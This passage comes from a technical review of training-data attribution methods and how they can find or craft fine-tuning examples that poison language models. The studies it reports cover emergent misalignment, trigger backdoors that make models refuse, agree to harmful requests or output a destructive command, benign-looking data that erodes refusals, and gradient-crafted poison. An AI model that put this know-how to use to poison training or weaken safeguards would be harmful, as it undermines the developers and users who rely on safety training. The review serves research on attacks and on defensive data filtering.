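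Their alternative, Concept Influence, replaces the answer with a probe for a trait such as malice. Write v for the probe's direction and a(x) for the activations at some layer, the numbers the model computes there as it reads a text x. The probe's reading is the dot product v · a(x). Concept Influence estimates how training on z would change that reading:

score(z) = −∇[v · a(x)]ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

This is the original influence function with f replaced by the probe's reading. For the revenge answer, the top themes were now slavery and oppression, conspiracy theories, and crime. The method still requires a test text x, but the text's wording matters less because the probe determines which part of the model's response counts.

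The change in target saves no computing time, since the formula still needs a gradient for every training example and the inverse curvature. Kowal and colleagues argue that two scores that are much faster to compute, Projection Difference and Vector Filter, are first-order approximations of Concept Influence, meaning they leave out the second derivatives in H. They make this argument by removing one part of the formula at a time.

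First they set H to the identity, as TracIn does. The score is then a dot product between the gradient of the probe's reading and the gradient of the training loss. The chain rule splits each gradient into two parts: how the weights affect the activations, and how the activations affect the result. Write J(x) for the table that shows how each activation responds to each weight for the text x, and ∇ₐL(z) for the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations. The score becomes:

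score(z) ≈ −vᵀ J(x) J(z)ᵀ ∇ₐL(z)

The product J(x)J(z)ᵀ describes how a change in the activations for the training text z affects the activations for the test text x. Calculating this product takes a lot of compute, so it is also replaced with the identity. This leaves −v · ∇ₐL(z), which measures whether training on z moves the activations along the probe's direction.

Next they replace this gradient with something that needs no gradient at all. Training moves the model from the answer it would give now towards the answer in the training data, so they use the difference in activations between those two answers. Call the training prompt p, the training answer y and the model's own answer y′:

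Projection Difference = v · [a(p, y) − a(p, y′)]

Vector Filter leaves out the model's own answer, and with it the time needed to write one:

Vector Filter = v · a(p, y)

The argument explains why the low-compute scores point in roughly the right direction, but it does not show how accurate they are. Setting J(x)J(z)ᵀ to the identity assumes that a push carries over from any training text to any test text at full strength and in the same direction. Kowal and colleagues make this assumption for efficiency and do not bound the resulting error. The step from a gradient to a difference in activations rests on an analogy between the two. Vector Filter also leaves out the model's own answer. As Kowal and colleagues acknowledge, it therefore gives a high score to an answer that strongly shows the trait even if the model would already have written something similar, in which case training on it changes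 little.

Their comparison of the scores supports only part of the argument. Concept Influence, Projection Difference and Vector Filter generally agreed more with one another than the last two, which use no gradients, did with ordinary influence functions. The probe that these three scores share therefore seems to strongly affect the ranking. Influence functions and Concept Influence, which share the gradients and the curvature, correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the four datasets. The researchers conclude that scores with and without gradients measure different notions of influence.

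The savings in time are large. These are their timings for 1,000 training examples:

| Method | What stands for the behaviour | Work for each training example | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | Example answers | A gradient, compared using inverse curvature | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | A probe, read on test texts | A gradient, compared using inverse curvature | 1,170 seconds |
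| Projection Difference | A probe | Writing the model's own answer, then reading both answers | 142 seconds |
| Vector Filter | A probe | Reading the training answer once | 57 seconds |

Projection Difference was about eight times as fast as influence functions, and Vector Filter about 20 times, even excluding the time influence functions need to calculate the inverse curvature. The gradient-based scores in this study also need a model already fine-tuned on the data, because the researchers took the example answers from that model. Projection Difference and Vector Filter work on the original model, so they can rank a dataset before anyone trains on it. When Kowal and colleagues retrained models using the rankings, no method was best in every setting.

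### What the estimates assume

The derivation holds only for very small changes. In the earlier example of nine numbers that average 5, adding one copy of 15 gave a predicted change of 1.11 and a true change of 1. Adding nine copies, so that the new value makes up half the data, gives a predicted change of 10 and a true change of 5. In that simple model, the predicted sizes are wrong but the examples are still ranked in the right order. In a neural network, the gradients change direction as the weights move, so the ranking can be wrong too.

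The derivation also assumes that training has reached a unique best set of weights, where the gradient is zero. Language models rarely meet this condition, because developers stop training early to save money and avoid overfitting, and because many settings of the weights may fit the data equally well. H may then have no inverse, or it may have negative curvature in some directions, so the formula no longer holds. EK-FAC avoids these problems by replacing H with the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation that never has negative curvature, and by adding the damping term.

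That repair changes what the score estimates. With these adjustments, the formula no longer describes full retraining, as *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) showed. It describes a more local change, the proximal Bregman response function, which is the set of weights that minimises:

(change in the model's outputs on its training data) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) × (distance from the current weights)²

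The score predicts what would happen if the model learned a little more from z while staying close to its present outputs and weights. Grosse and colleagues tested EK-FAC against this local response, so their accuracy results do not show how well it predicts the effect of retraining. They expected EK-FAC to miss large reorganisations inside a model.

Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) proved in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* that influence functions don't strictly need a unique optimum. If the model is at a point where the gradient is zero and H has an inverse, a slightly changed loss also has a zero-gradient point nearby, and the influence formula locates it. But retraining isn't guaranteed to end there. Two training runs with slightly different losses can diverge exponentially as the updates add up, and the researchers observed such divergence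 in a text model and an image model. They conclude that influence scores can predict the effect of a limited number of further training steps, but not of training from scratch. These tools are therefore better suited to short fine-tuning runs than to pretraining.

TracIn does not require the model to have reached an optimum, but it does assume that effects add up over time. Its score is a sum over training steps, so it does not account for how changing one step alters the starting weights for every later step. Schioppa and colleagues worked out the missing term, which multiplies the change accumulated so far by the curvature at each step. Including this term therefore requires curvature, which TracIn was designed to avoid.

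Summing scores over a group also assumes that the examples' effects add up. Each of the nine copies of 15 has a predicted effect of 1.11, but their combined effect is only half the sum. Examples can also reinforce one another, which a sum of separate scores would miss. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) extends the local response to groups and tests simplified estimates against the full, nonlinear response. The assumption matters a great deal when selecting data, because each score describes a small change to the complete dataset, whereas keeping only the top-ranked 5% removes the other 95%, along with most of the data that determined the curvature.

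## Can rankings find the most harmful part of a poison set?

Two research groups have tested this by retraining models on parts of a ranked fine-tuning set, and in both studies the rankings identified the more harmful examples. An attacker would gain less than the largest reported effects suggest, because simpler ways of choosing data produce part of the same effect.

### Rankings on half-benign data

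Kowal and colleagues used four datasets, on medical advice, computer code, political opinions and school mathematics. Half of the answers in each were sound, and the other half contained dangerous medical advice, code with security holes, extreme opinions backed by invented statistics, or faulty arithmetic. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on each dataset and had another model score, from 0 to 100, how strongly its answers to test questions showed a trait they called "evil". They then ranked the examples with influence functions, Concept Influence and the two faster probe-based scores, Projection Difference and Vector Filter, and retrained the model on parts of the data.

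Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially lowered the evil score on every dataset, and training on only the highest-ranked examples raised it. The top 10–20% could produce a model substantially more evil than the full dataset did. The clearest case was insecure code. Training on the full dataset gave a score of roughly 1%, while training on the selected subset that Kowal and colleagues report gave around 10%, which is still low.

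The methods differed in reliability. Concept Influence worked best for the evil trait on Qwen2.5-7B. The probe-based scores beat influence functions on medical advice and opinions, where the training data resembles the test questions, but Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematics dataset. For sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them, Projection Difference worked best on opinions and medical advice. On a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, influence functions did worse than the methods that use a probe. Insecure code caused no misalignment in that model, so there was little for a ranking to find.

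### The dilution objection

The benign half of each dataset makes these results hard to interpret. Suppose a dataset has 500 bad examples and 500 benign ones, and a tool keeps 200. If the tool can tell bad from benign, all 200 will be bad. The new model then trains on undiluted bad data, and its score may rise even if the tool has no idea which bad examples are the most potent. For subsets of equal size, the gain over the full dataset is the sum of two parts:

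gain from undoing dilution = score(random bad examples) − score(full mixture)

gain from ranking = score(top-ranked examples) − score(random bad examples)

An attacker who wrote or collected the bad examples already knows which ones they are, so they need no tool to remove the examples that dilute them. Attribution offers this attacker only the additional gain from ranking the bad examples. Kowal and colleagues compare their selected subsets with the full mixture, which measures the gains from removing dilution and from ranking together.

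Other experiments suggest that dilution matters a great deal for code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on datasets of 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad examples. Mild misalignment appeared when 75% of the code was insecure. For health advice, making 25% of the examples subtly wrong was enough. If Qwen2.5-7B behaves similarly, a dataset of half secure and half insecure code contains too little insecure code to cause misalignment. Removing the secure half would then raise the score, whichever insecure examples remained. By the same reasoning, removing the good examples should matter less for medical advice, because 50% bad advice is already well above the 25% that had an effect.

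Benign data of a different kind can suppress the measured effect even more. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. On standard test questions, at most 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. But when the questions asked for answers in a format that resembled the coding examples, those figures rose to 25.0% and 43.3%. The benign conversations had lowered misalignment on the standard test without removing it from the models. So if a score rises after the benign half of a dataset is removed, some of the increase may be misbehaviour that the model had already learned from the full mixture.

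Attribution methods may also differ partly because some are better at telling bad examples from benign ones. In one variant of their experiment, Kowal and colleagues removed whole themes from the opinions dataset instead of single examples. Concept Influence changed the evil score more than influence functions did. Once more than half the data was gone, it had also removed more of the bad examples, which the researchers suggest could explain its advantage.

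None of this rules out a gain from ranking. Kowal and colleagues note that some bad examples produce a higher trait score than others. Measuring that difference cleanly requires a dataset with no benign examples to remove.

### Rankings when every example is bad

Paulo and colleagues ran that test on bad advice about careers, education and car maintenance, using datasets that Wang and colleagues had created. For each filtered dataset they trained 12 models, one for each combination of four random initialisations and three data orderings, to limit the effect of chance. They asked each model 44 questions, ten times each. A second model graded the answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers counted anything below 3 as misaligned. The grader rated more than 95% of the answers from their main model, OLMo 3 7B, as aligned before fine-tuning.

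To rank the training examples, the researchers first needed a gradient that represents misalignment. They sampled answers from a model already trained on the bad advice and weighted each answer's gradient by how far its grade was above or below the average for that question. Better and worse answers counted in opposite directions, so features they share, such as being in English or giving advice, largely cancelled out. They then scored the training examples against this gradient with EK-FAC and, separately, with gradient similarity.

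Removing the most influential fifth of the career advice lowered the misalignment rate from about 45% to 40%, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Every example was bad, so the difference can't come from removing good examples that had diluted the bad ones. The other two subjects showed the same pattern. EK-FAC was only slightly better than gradient similarity, so accounting for curvature added little.

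The differences were larger between small training subsets. For example, misalignment rates ranged from about 20% to 60% among models trained on 5% selections. In another test, the researchers divided the ranked career advice into ten equal groups and trained a separate model on each. The most influential tenth produced a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points higher than a random tenth did, and the least influential tenth produced one about 20 points lower. The rate generally fell across the whole ranking, though not at every step, so the scores are informative about ordinary examples as well as extreme ones.

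The researchers used the same questions to compute the scores and to test the models, so a ranking could have been tuned to those particular questions. But the results were much the same when they computed scores from only half of the questions and tested on all of them. Scores based on one type of question, such as safety emergencies, also predicted behaviour on the other types.

The pattern held for ten other models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 14 billion weights. In each, removing the most influential fifth produced less misalignment than removing the least influential fifth, though the gap was sometimes smaller than in OLMo. Each model's own scores determined which examples were removed before it was retrained. Scores from another model generally worked less well.

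Training on low-ranked examples alone still produced a misaligned model, though a less misaligned one. These examples also taught the narrow lesson less effectively. After training on the least influential fifth, the rate of bad answers within the training subject fell from about 95% to slightly below 80%. The ranking therefore partly reflects how strongly an example teaches bad advice, rather than how readily that lesson spreads to other subjects.

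### How much attribution adds

Paulo and colleagues compared influence scores with random choice and with WildGuard, an open classifier that flags harmful requests and responses. WildGuard uses only the text and needs no gradients from the model under attack. It labelled all the bad advice as harmful, but the researchers could still rank the examples by the probability it gave that label.

Influence scores were clearly better than WildGuard's ratings for trimming a dataset. Removing the fifth of the career advice that WildGuard rated most harmful made no significant difference, much like removing a random fifth. Removing the fifth that WildGuard rated least harmful raised the rate only to about 47%. The rates after removing the top and bottom fifths differed by almost 15 percentage points for influence functions and by about two for WildGuard.

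The classifier did better at choosing small subsets. The 5% subsets chosen by WildGuard and by influence scores both led to more misaligned answers. When the researchers trained on separate tenths of each dataset, WildGuard's ranking also predicted the results, although the differences between its groups were mostly smaller. An attacker without access to gradients could therefore get some of the benefit from a freely available text classifier.

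Other simple rankings were weaker. An example's length and the model's loss on it predicted little or nothing. Paulo and colleagues also had a language model grade the examples on five properties, including how wrong and how subtle the advice was. Some grades correlated moderately with influence, but selecting examples by them changed the misalignment rate less than selecting by influence did. The researchers did not find a convincing explanation of what makes an example influential.

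They also repeated the experiment on a dataset of half good and half bad career advice, which is close to the design Kowal and colleagues used. WildGuard ranked a randomly chosen bad example as more harmful than a randomly chosen good one 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.71% for EK-FAC. With either method, training on the fifth of the data ranked most harmful produced more misalignment than training on a random fifth, and training on the fifth ranked least harmful produced none.

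This supports the dilution objection, since a classifier that only reads text could achieve much of the effect on mixed data. But dilution doesn't explain all of the results. When the researchers removed the top fifth instead, EK-FAC lowered misalignment slightly more than WildGuard did, even though it removed fewer bad examples. The bad examples it removed must have been more potent.

The ranking's usefulness to an attacker also depends on their goal. A random 5% of the career advice was as effective as the full set, so someone who only wants a broadly misaligned model can use a small dataset without any attribution. The ranking helps someone who wants a higher rate of misaligned answers from a set of the same size. Adding more random examples did not raise that rate in this experiment.

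The results are less informative about the smallest useful set. Training repeatedly on the most influential 1% (59 examples) produced most of the misalignment of a full run, while training repeatedly on the least influential 1% barely raised the rate. Potency clearly matters at that size, but this compares the two ends of the ranking. An attacker would care about the gain over 59 random examples, which is probably smaller.

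### Backdoors in language models

Rankings have been less reliable for backdoors that depend on only a handful of poisoned examples. *Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) studied three backdoors in Llama-3-8B, which were meant to make the model respectively refuse harmless requests, output a destructive computer command and agree to harmful requests when a trigger was present. With the number of poisoned examples fixed, attack success rates ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which examples the researchers used. A good selection method could therefore help an attacker considerably.

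Five influence-based rankings averaged between 23% and 40% success across the three backdoors, against 24% for random sets. Even this comparison favours the rankings. For each one, the researchers tried its ten highest-ranked sets and reported the most promising, while the random figure is an average over all the sets they drew. They then gave the strongest ranking and random choice 1,500 trials each, where a trial is a complete fine-tuning run followed by a test:

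| Selection | Refusing | Command | Agreeing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sets, average result | 4% | 39% | 28% | 24% |
| Strongest ranking, best of 10 trials | 42% | 47% | 31% | 40% |
| Strongest ranking, best of 1,500 trials | 58% | 68% | 41% | 56% |
| Random sets, best of 1,500 trials | 39% | 76% | 52% | 56% |

With equal numbers of trials, the ranking and random choice tied on average. The ranking was better for the refusal backdoor and worse for the other two. It may still save effort for an attacker who can run only a few trials, but the table can't show this because it has no result for random choice with ten trials.

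The main weakness of these rankings is that they score each example separately. For the refusal backdoor, a set of the individually strongest examples succeeded 49% of the time, while a set of the same size built by testing combinations reached 76%. Copies of the single strongest example did not work at all. A selection method that learned from the measured success of whole sets averaged 77% across the three backdoors with the same 1,500 trials, so the rankings left considerable room for improvement.

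Searching a larger pool for high-scoring examples could even weaken the attack. On a smaller model, Muhamed and colleagues enlarged the pool of candidates from 900 to 50,000. The examples selected using one ranking had higher influence scores, but the attack success rate fell from 36% to 16%.

The results probably differ from those of the bad-advice experiments because the selected sets differ in size. Among hundreds of examples, errors in individual scores tend to average out, and some duplication matters little. In a set of a few examples, one redundant choice wastes a large part of the poison budget. However, the two studies also measure different behaviours, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of size.

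### Choosing images for a backdoor

Researchers have studied sample selection for longer in image classification, where it means choosing which training images to alter. In the usual attack, the attacker adds a small pattern to the selected images and changes their labels to a chosen class. The trained model then assigns that class to any image with the pattern.

*Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2022), an early study, favoured poisoned images that the model learned and then forgot during training. This method needed only 47% to 75% as many poisoned images as random selection to reach the same success rate. With the same number of images, it raised the success rate by only about two to five percentage points. Both results can be right because the success rate was already high, and at that level each further point takes many more randomly selected images. *Explore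 the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks* (2023) extended the approach and also reported gains in text and audio classification.

*BackdoorBench* (2024), an independent comparison, was less favourable to selection. It tested random choice against three selection strategies. When 1% of the training images were poisoned, random choice and one of the strategies generally beat the other two. At 10%, most strategies performed about equally well. *BackdoorBench* concluded that finding a method more effective and stable than random choice remained an open problem.

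*Influence-Based Fair Selection for Sample-Discriminative Backdoor Attacks* (Wei, He et al., 2025) introduced influence functions to this line of work. Its method beat random choice and earlier selection methods in most tests, typically by a few percentage points, with larger gains when the trigger was very faint. Besides using influence scores, the researchers balanced the selection across image classes and considered only images typical of their class. On one dataset, influence scores alone gave a success rate of 64.5%, and the two additions raised it to 70.9%. Restricting the candidates to typical images improved the results even though it left fewer images to choose from.

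*Diversity Matters* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later compared this method with six others, including random choice, on three image datasets with two kinds of trigger. The influence-based method beat random choice in all six settings, by 1 to 17 percentage points. The largest gap is uncertain because random choice's results varied widely across the five runs in that setting. Averaged over the six settings, the influence-based method succeeded 89% of the time and random choice 83%.

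A method that uses no gradients from the attacked model outperformed both, averaging 96%. Yang and colleagues designed it to choose images that together represent the variety in the dataset, instead of scoring each image separately. It selected the images in 5 to 47 seconds, depending on the dataset, while the influence-based method took between 11 minutes and almost six hours. As with the language-model backdoors, avoiding redundancy within the set mattered more than finding the strongest individual examples. The image results apply only loosely to chatbots, because a chatbot's training examples have no one-word label to change.

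## Can rankings find harmless-looking examples that weaken a model's safety training?

A text classifier labelled all of Paulo and colleagues' bad advice as harmful, so a provider could have blocked it before training. Rankings can also find examples that weaken a model's refusals without containing openly harmful content. In open models with seven or eight billion weights, the highest-ranked ordinary examples did far more damage than random ones, while the lowest-ranked did little or none. However, the early rankings were unreliable and sometimes in reverse order.

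### Why ordinary data weakens refusals

Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary data also makes models refuse less. Most later studies use the same two datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, which pair everyday instructions with helpful answers. In *DataShield* (2026), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 random examples from each. The original model gave harmful answers to 11% of the requests in DirectHarm4, a set of harmful test prompts. That rate rose to 62% after training on Alpaca and to 81% after training on Dolly. The effect was smaller in Llama-3-8B, whose rate rose from 13% to 24% after training on Alpaca. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports a similar effect in models that process sound, and its size depends on the component that encodes the audio.

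A fine-tuned model might answer a harmful request because it no longer recognises the harm, or because it recognises the harm and complies anyway. To tell these apart, Zhang and colleagues measured two directions in Llama-3-8B's activations, one separating harmful requests from harmless ones and another separating answers that comply with a harmful request from those that refuse it. The two directions are almost at right angles in the model's middle layers, so its activations can change along one without changing much along the other.

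In *DataShield*, fine-tuning a model on ordinary data barely changed the harmfulness signal in its activations but clearly raised the compliance signal. Harmful and harmless requests also remained easy to tell apart in the activations. The researchers conclude that the model still recognises harmful requests but has become more inclined to comply with any request. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* supports this distinction by changing activations directly. Pushing them along the harmfulness direction could make a model treat harmless instructions as harmful, whereas pushing them along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing that judgement. The evidence in *DataShield* is weaker because it comes from measurements on one model and does not show that the rise in compliance causes the harmful answers.

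Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, found a matching pattern in the weights. They measured how a model's weights move when it trains on openly harmful data, then tracked movement in that direction while three models trained on Alpaca or Dolly. The movement grew steadily in every case, but safety did not always fall at the same pace. In Qwen3-8B, much of the movement came early in training and most of the loss of safety came later. A model's weights can apparently move some way in the harmful direction before it largely stops refusing harmful requests. This suggests that the damage builds up over many examples, and a ranking is useful if some of them contribute much more than others.

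### Ranking by resemblance to harmful examples

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, were the first to look for harmless-looking examples that weaken safety training. They used keywords to remove openly harmful entries from Alpaca and Dolly and ranked the rest in two ways. The gradient ranking places examples higher if training on them would push the model towards a few known harmful answers and away from refusals of the same requests. The activation ranking places examples higher if they produce activations in the model similar to those produced by the harmful answers.

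They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 highest-ranked examples and gave it 520 harmful requests. The attack success rate is the share of answers that GPT-3.5 gave the worst harm rating, averaged over five training runs:

| Fine-tuning data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 examples, activation ranking | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| 100 examples, gradient ranking | 66.5% | 53.3% |
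| Whole dataset | 34.6% | 44.8% |

The rate was 0% before fine-tuning and 65.8% after training on 100 openly harmful examples. The selected Alpaca examples therefore did about as much damage as openly harmful ones. A simpler measure, the share of answers without any refusal wording, was also about 95% for both. The comparison with the whole dataset is less direct because the researchers used a different training procedure for it.

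The Dolly results were weaker and noisier. The gradient ranking's 53.3% had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points across the five runs. Subject matter explains part of the Alpaca effect, since 100 examples the researchers chose only for their maths content gave a rate of 56.3%.

The researchers also ranked a dataset containing only school maths problems. The top of the gradient ranking gave a rate of 53.4%, compared with 41.0% for random examples and 19.4% for the bottom. The model learned about the same amount of maths from each of the three sets, with accuracy between 19% and 21% on new problems. The activation ranking was reversed on this dataset, with a rate of 18.3% for its top 100 examples and 47.3% for its bottom 100.

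The gradient ranking worked only because it used refusals as well as harmful answers. When He and colleagues ranked Dolly by similarity to the harmful answers alone, the top 100 examples gave a rate of 4.9% and the bottom 100 gave 47.9%, the reverse of what the ranking should produce. On Alpaca, the same method gave roughly 50% for both the top and bottom 100. When the ranking also used refusals, the bottom 100 gave 3.8% on Alpaca and 17.5% on Dolly.

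He and colleagues suspect that factors not captured by similarity to harmful answers can also raise the attack success rate, but they did not identify them. The one-sided score may also be noisy, because a harmful answer's gradient reflects its wording and format as well as its harm. Paulo and colleagues' method subtracts the gradient of a refusal to the same request, which removes some of what the two gradients have in common.

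### Both ends of the ranking on newer models

Zhang and colleagues use their compliance direction to rank examples. Their score has the same form as Projection Difference, with compliance as the trait. To avoid generating the model's own answer, they substitute the model's activations at the end of the prompt.

They ranked both datasets for three models, then fine-tuned each model on the 1,000 highest-ranked examples and, separately, on the 1,000 lowest-ranked. These are the shares of DirectHarm4 requests that received a harmful answer:

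| Model and dataset | Before fine-tuning | Random 1,000 | Top 1,000 | Bottom 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, Alpaca | 12.8% | 36.8% | 63.8% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, Dolly | 12.8% | 37.0% | 91.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 11.0% | 26.3% | 47.0% | 0.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 11.0% | 21.5% | 84.8% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Alpaca | 9.5% | 26.3% | 45.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Dolly | 9.5% | 26.8% | 83.5% | 10.2% |

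In five of the six cases, the lowest-ranked examples left the model safer than before fine-tuning. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) had already found much the same on these models with a different score in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*. They located the layer that most affects whether a model refuses, then compared each example's activations there with those of harmful answers and refusals. On Dolly, fine-tuning on their top 1,000 examples gave rates of 79% to 84%, and fine-tuning on their bottom 1,000 gave 4% to 10%.

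The two studies agree about the top- and bottom-ranked examples but not about random ones. In Li and colleagues' experiments, 1,000 random Dolly examples gave rates of 51% to 55%, compared with the 22% to 37% that Zhang and colleagues report. Some of Zhang and colleagues' random results on another set of harmful requests are identical for Alpaca and Dolly, which suggests an error. Largely because the random baselines differ, ranking added 54 to 63 percentage points over random choice on Dolly in Zhang and colleagues' figures, but only 24 to 33 in Li and colleagues'.

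Wang and colleagues ran a harder test, checking whether a ranking puts a whole dataset in the right order. They divided 5,000 examples into five equal groups, from highest-ranked to lowest, and trained a separate model on each. If the ranking is right, each group should do less damage than the one before it. Their own score compares the update from each example with the directions in which harmful and safety training move the weights. It ordered the groups correctly in 10 of 12 tests.

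Earlier methods did much worse. He and colleagues' gradient ranking got the order right in one of six tests, and their activation ranking in none. With Qwen3-8B and Dolly, the group that the gradient ranking placed highest produced an attack success rate of 3.5%, compared with 15.6% for the lowest group. Li and colleagues' method also failed all six tests, although it often separated the top and bottom groups widely. Finding the extremes is evidently easier than sorting the middle. That matters less to an attacker, who needs only the top of the ranking, than to a provider that wants to keep most of a dataset and so also needs the middle to be right.

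### How much a text classifier can detect

Li and colleagues note that standard content filters are designed to flag clearly harmful text, which these examples mostly lack. A filter that blocks only such text will let them through. But a classifier can also rank examples by how likely each is to be unsafe, and that ranking is informative even when every example would pass the filter.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with Llama Guard, an open safety classifier. Its top 1,000 Dolly examples gave harmful-answer rates of 82.5% on Llama-3-8B and 80.0% on Qwen2.5-7B, close to those of their own method. On Llama-3.1-8B the rate was only 40.8%, less than half as much. The classifier was poor at finding safe data in Dolly, where its bottom 1,000 examples still gave rates of 51% to 67%.

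Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with a reward model, which scores text for safety. The reward model separated the top and bottom groups by 43.8 percentage points on average, compared with 49.9 for their method, but it put all five groups in the right order in only one of six tests.

A text classifier may find examples that weaken safety training more easily in Dolly than in cleaner datasets, because some of the high-scoring Dolly examples that Zhang and colleagues print involve mild misconduct. On a different fine-tuning set, filtering with a text-based judge barely improved a Qwen model's safety, while Reddy and colleagues' gradient-based filter improved it more.

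Zhang and colleagues and Li and colleagues both found that high-ranked examples also tend to have longer answers. Neither study includes a simple ranking by length in its main comparisons, so it is unclear how much of the effect choosing examples by length alone would reproduce.

### Similarity within a dataset

All these gradient and activation rankings need examples of harmful answers for reference. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, asked whether an attacker could do without these reference examples. They sorted Alpaca into 20 groups of examples with similar activations and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 random examples from one group. By their measure, this did 15.7% more damage than fine-tuning on the top 100 from He and colleagues' activation ranking, and 16.3% more when they used Dolly instead of Alpaca.

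The researchers suggest that a model overfits when its fine-tuning examples are too alike, and loses its safety training as a result. However, they chose the Alpaca group for its format, which was already common among the examples He and colleagues selected, so harmful references influenced the choice indirectly. Similarity among examples is probably not enough by itself, since the safest Dolly examples in Zhang and colleagues' ranking also came mainly from a few kinds of task, such as classification and extracting information from a passage.

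Still, the result contrasts with the backdoor experiments, in which redundant examples wasted part of the poison budget. A backdoor requires the model to learn a specific link between a trigger and a behaviour. Weakening refusals only requires a general shift towards compliance, which many similar examples may produce.

Hsiung and colleagues also safety-trained versions of Llama-2 on data that was either similar or dissimilar to a later fine-tuning task. In most comparisons, the similar safety data left the model more harmful after fine-tuning, by up to 10.3 percentage points. The damage an ordinary example does therefore depends partly on the model's earlier training, although the examples He and colleagues selected also weakened several other models.

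### What the rankings offer attackers and providers

These rankings help an attacker avoid openly harmful content, but they do not help an attacker use fewer examples. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, 100 selected examples did about as much damage as 100 openly harmful ones, and Qi and colleagues got a rate of 50% from the same model with ten harmful examples.

This mainly benefits the customer of a fine-tuning service, who supplies all the data. In the experiments that found the largest effects, the selected examples made up the entire fine-tuning set. An outside contributor's examples would be mixed with many others, which probably weakens their effect. Training on all of Alpaca, which includes He and colleagues' top 100 examples, did only about half as much damage as training on those 100 alone.

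Providers can use the same scores to remove risky data. When Zhang and colleagues removed the highest-ranked fifth of 10,000 examples, Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful answers fell from 62% to 33% on Alpaca and from 81% to 47% on Dolly. These lower rates are still far above the original 11%, so the remaining four-fifths also weakened safety considerably. Keeping only the lowest-ranked examples protects safety much better, but it discards most of the dataset, including many of the open-ended questions that a general assistant needs in its training.

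Filtering out a fifth of the data does not necessarily make a model less useful. When Li and colleagues filtered datasets on programming, medicine and maths, the models performed within about one percentage point of those trained after random removal. But the safety benefit was small on larger models. In three models with 32 to 72 billion weights, filtering a medical dataset lowered the rate of harmful answers by 0.5, 0.8 and 6 percentage points compared with random removal.

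## Can gradients be used to craft poisoned examples?

An attacker can use gradients to work out how to alter a training example so that training on it changes the model in a chosen way. This works well in image classifiers, where barely visible changes to a small share of the training images can make a newly trained network mislabel a picture the attacker has chosen. The main advantage is that these changes are harder to spot than openly mislabelled images, which are at least as effective and need no gradients. In language models, small gradient-guided edits have had very weak effects so far.

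### Poisoning as a two-level problem

An attacker who crafts poison has to predict the outcome of someone else's training run. Huang, Geiping and colleagues, in *MetaPoison* (2020), write this as one optimisation problem inside another. Suppose the attacker wants a model to give a target image x the wrong label y′. Let P be the poisoned examples and θ*(P) the weights that training produces when the data includes P. The attacker's problem is the outer one:

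choose P to minimise L(x, y′; θ*(P))

The victim, meaning whoever trains the model, solves the inner problem:

θ*(P) = the weights that minimise the training loss on the clean data and P together

Changing a pixel in a poisoned image helps the attacker only through its effect on the trained weights, θ*(P). To find the best change, the attacker needs to know how these weights respond to every pixel. Calculating this exactly requires tracing each pixel's effect through every update of the training run, about 100,000 in the setting Huang and colleagues studied. The attacker would then have to repeat the calculation after each small improvement to the poison.

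Even an exact answer would hold for only one training run. The victim starts from random weights and processes the examples in a random order, and the attacker knows neither. Huang and colleagues found that poison crafted on a single network was too closely fitted to that network's weights and failed to steer new networks.

### From simple classifiers to neural networks

The exact approach is feasible for simple models. According to Huang and colleagues, Biggio and colleagues used it in 2012 to poison support vector machines. The training problem for these classifiers has no misleading local solutions, so an attacker can calculate how the solution changes when one example changes. In 2017 Muñoz-González and colleagues tried to extend the approach to neural networks by tracing backwards through training. Their attack worked on simple models but not on deep networks, and they concluded that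 deep networks were more resistant to poisoning.

Koh and Liang found a shortcut the same year by adapting the influence function. Changing an example z to z + δ amounts to removing z and adding z + δ, so its estimated effect is the difference between two influences. For a small δ this becomes:

change in weights ≈ −(1/N) × H⁻¹ [∇_z ∇_θ L(z, θ*)] δ

The term in square brackets measures how the example's gradient changes as each pixel changes. In the earlier model that averages nine numbers, raising one number by 3 gives a predicted shift of 3/9, which is exactly right. Multiplying the change in weights by the gradient of the target's loss shows which way to move each pixel. The attacker needs only one trained model and doesn't have to retrain it for each possible change.

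Koh and Liang's test was easier than most real cases. Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026), who built on the same formula in *Infusion*, report that the classifier only had to tell dogs from fish and that its internal features stayed frozen during retraining. Freezing the features makes the inner problem about as simple as a support vector machine's. Altering two training images instead of one raised the success rate from 57% to 77%.

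Another shortcut, feature collision, alters a training image until the network's internal representation of it nearly matches that of the target. The victim's model then has trouble distinguishing the two. This works when the victim fine-tunes a network whose internal features barely change, but fails when the victim trains from scratch, because the new network develops different features.

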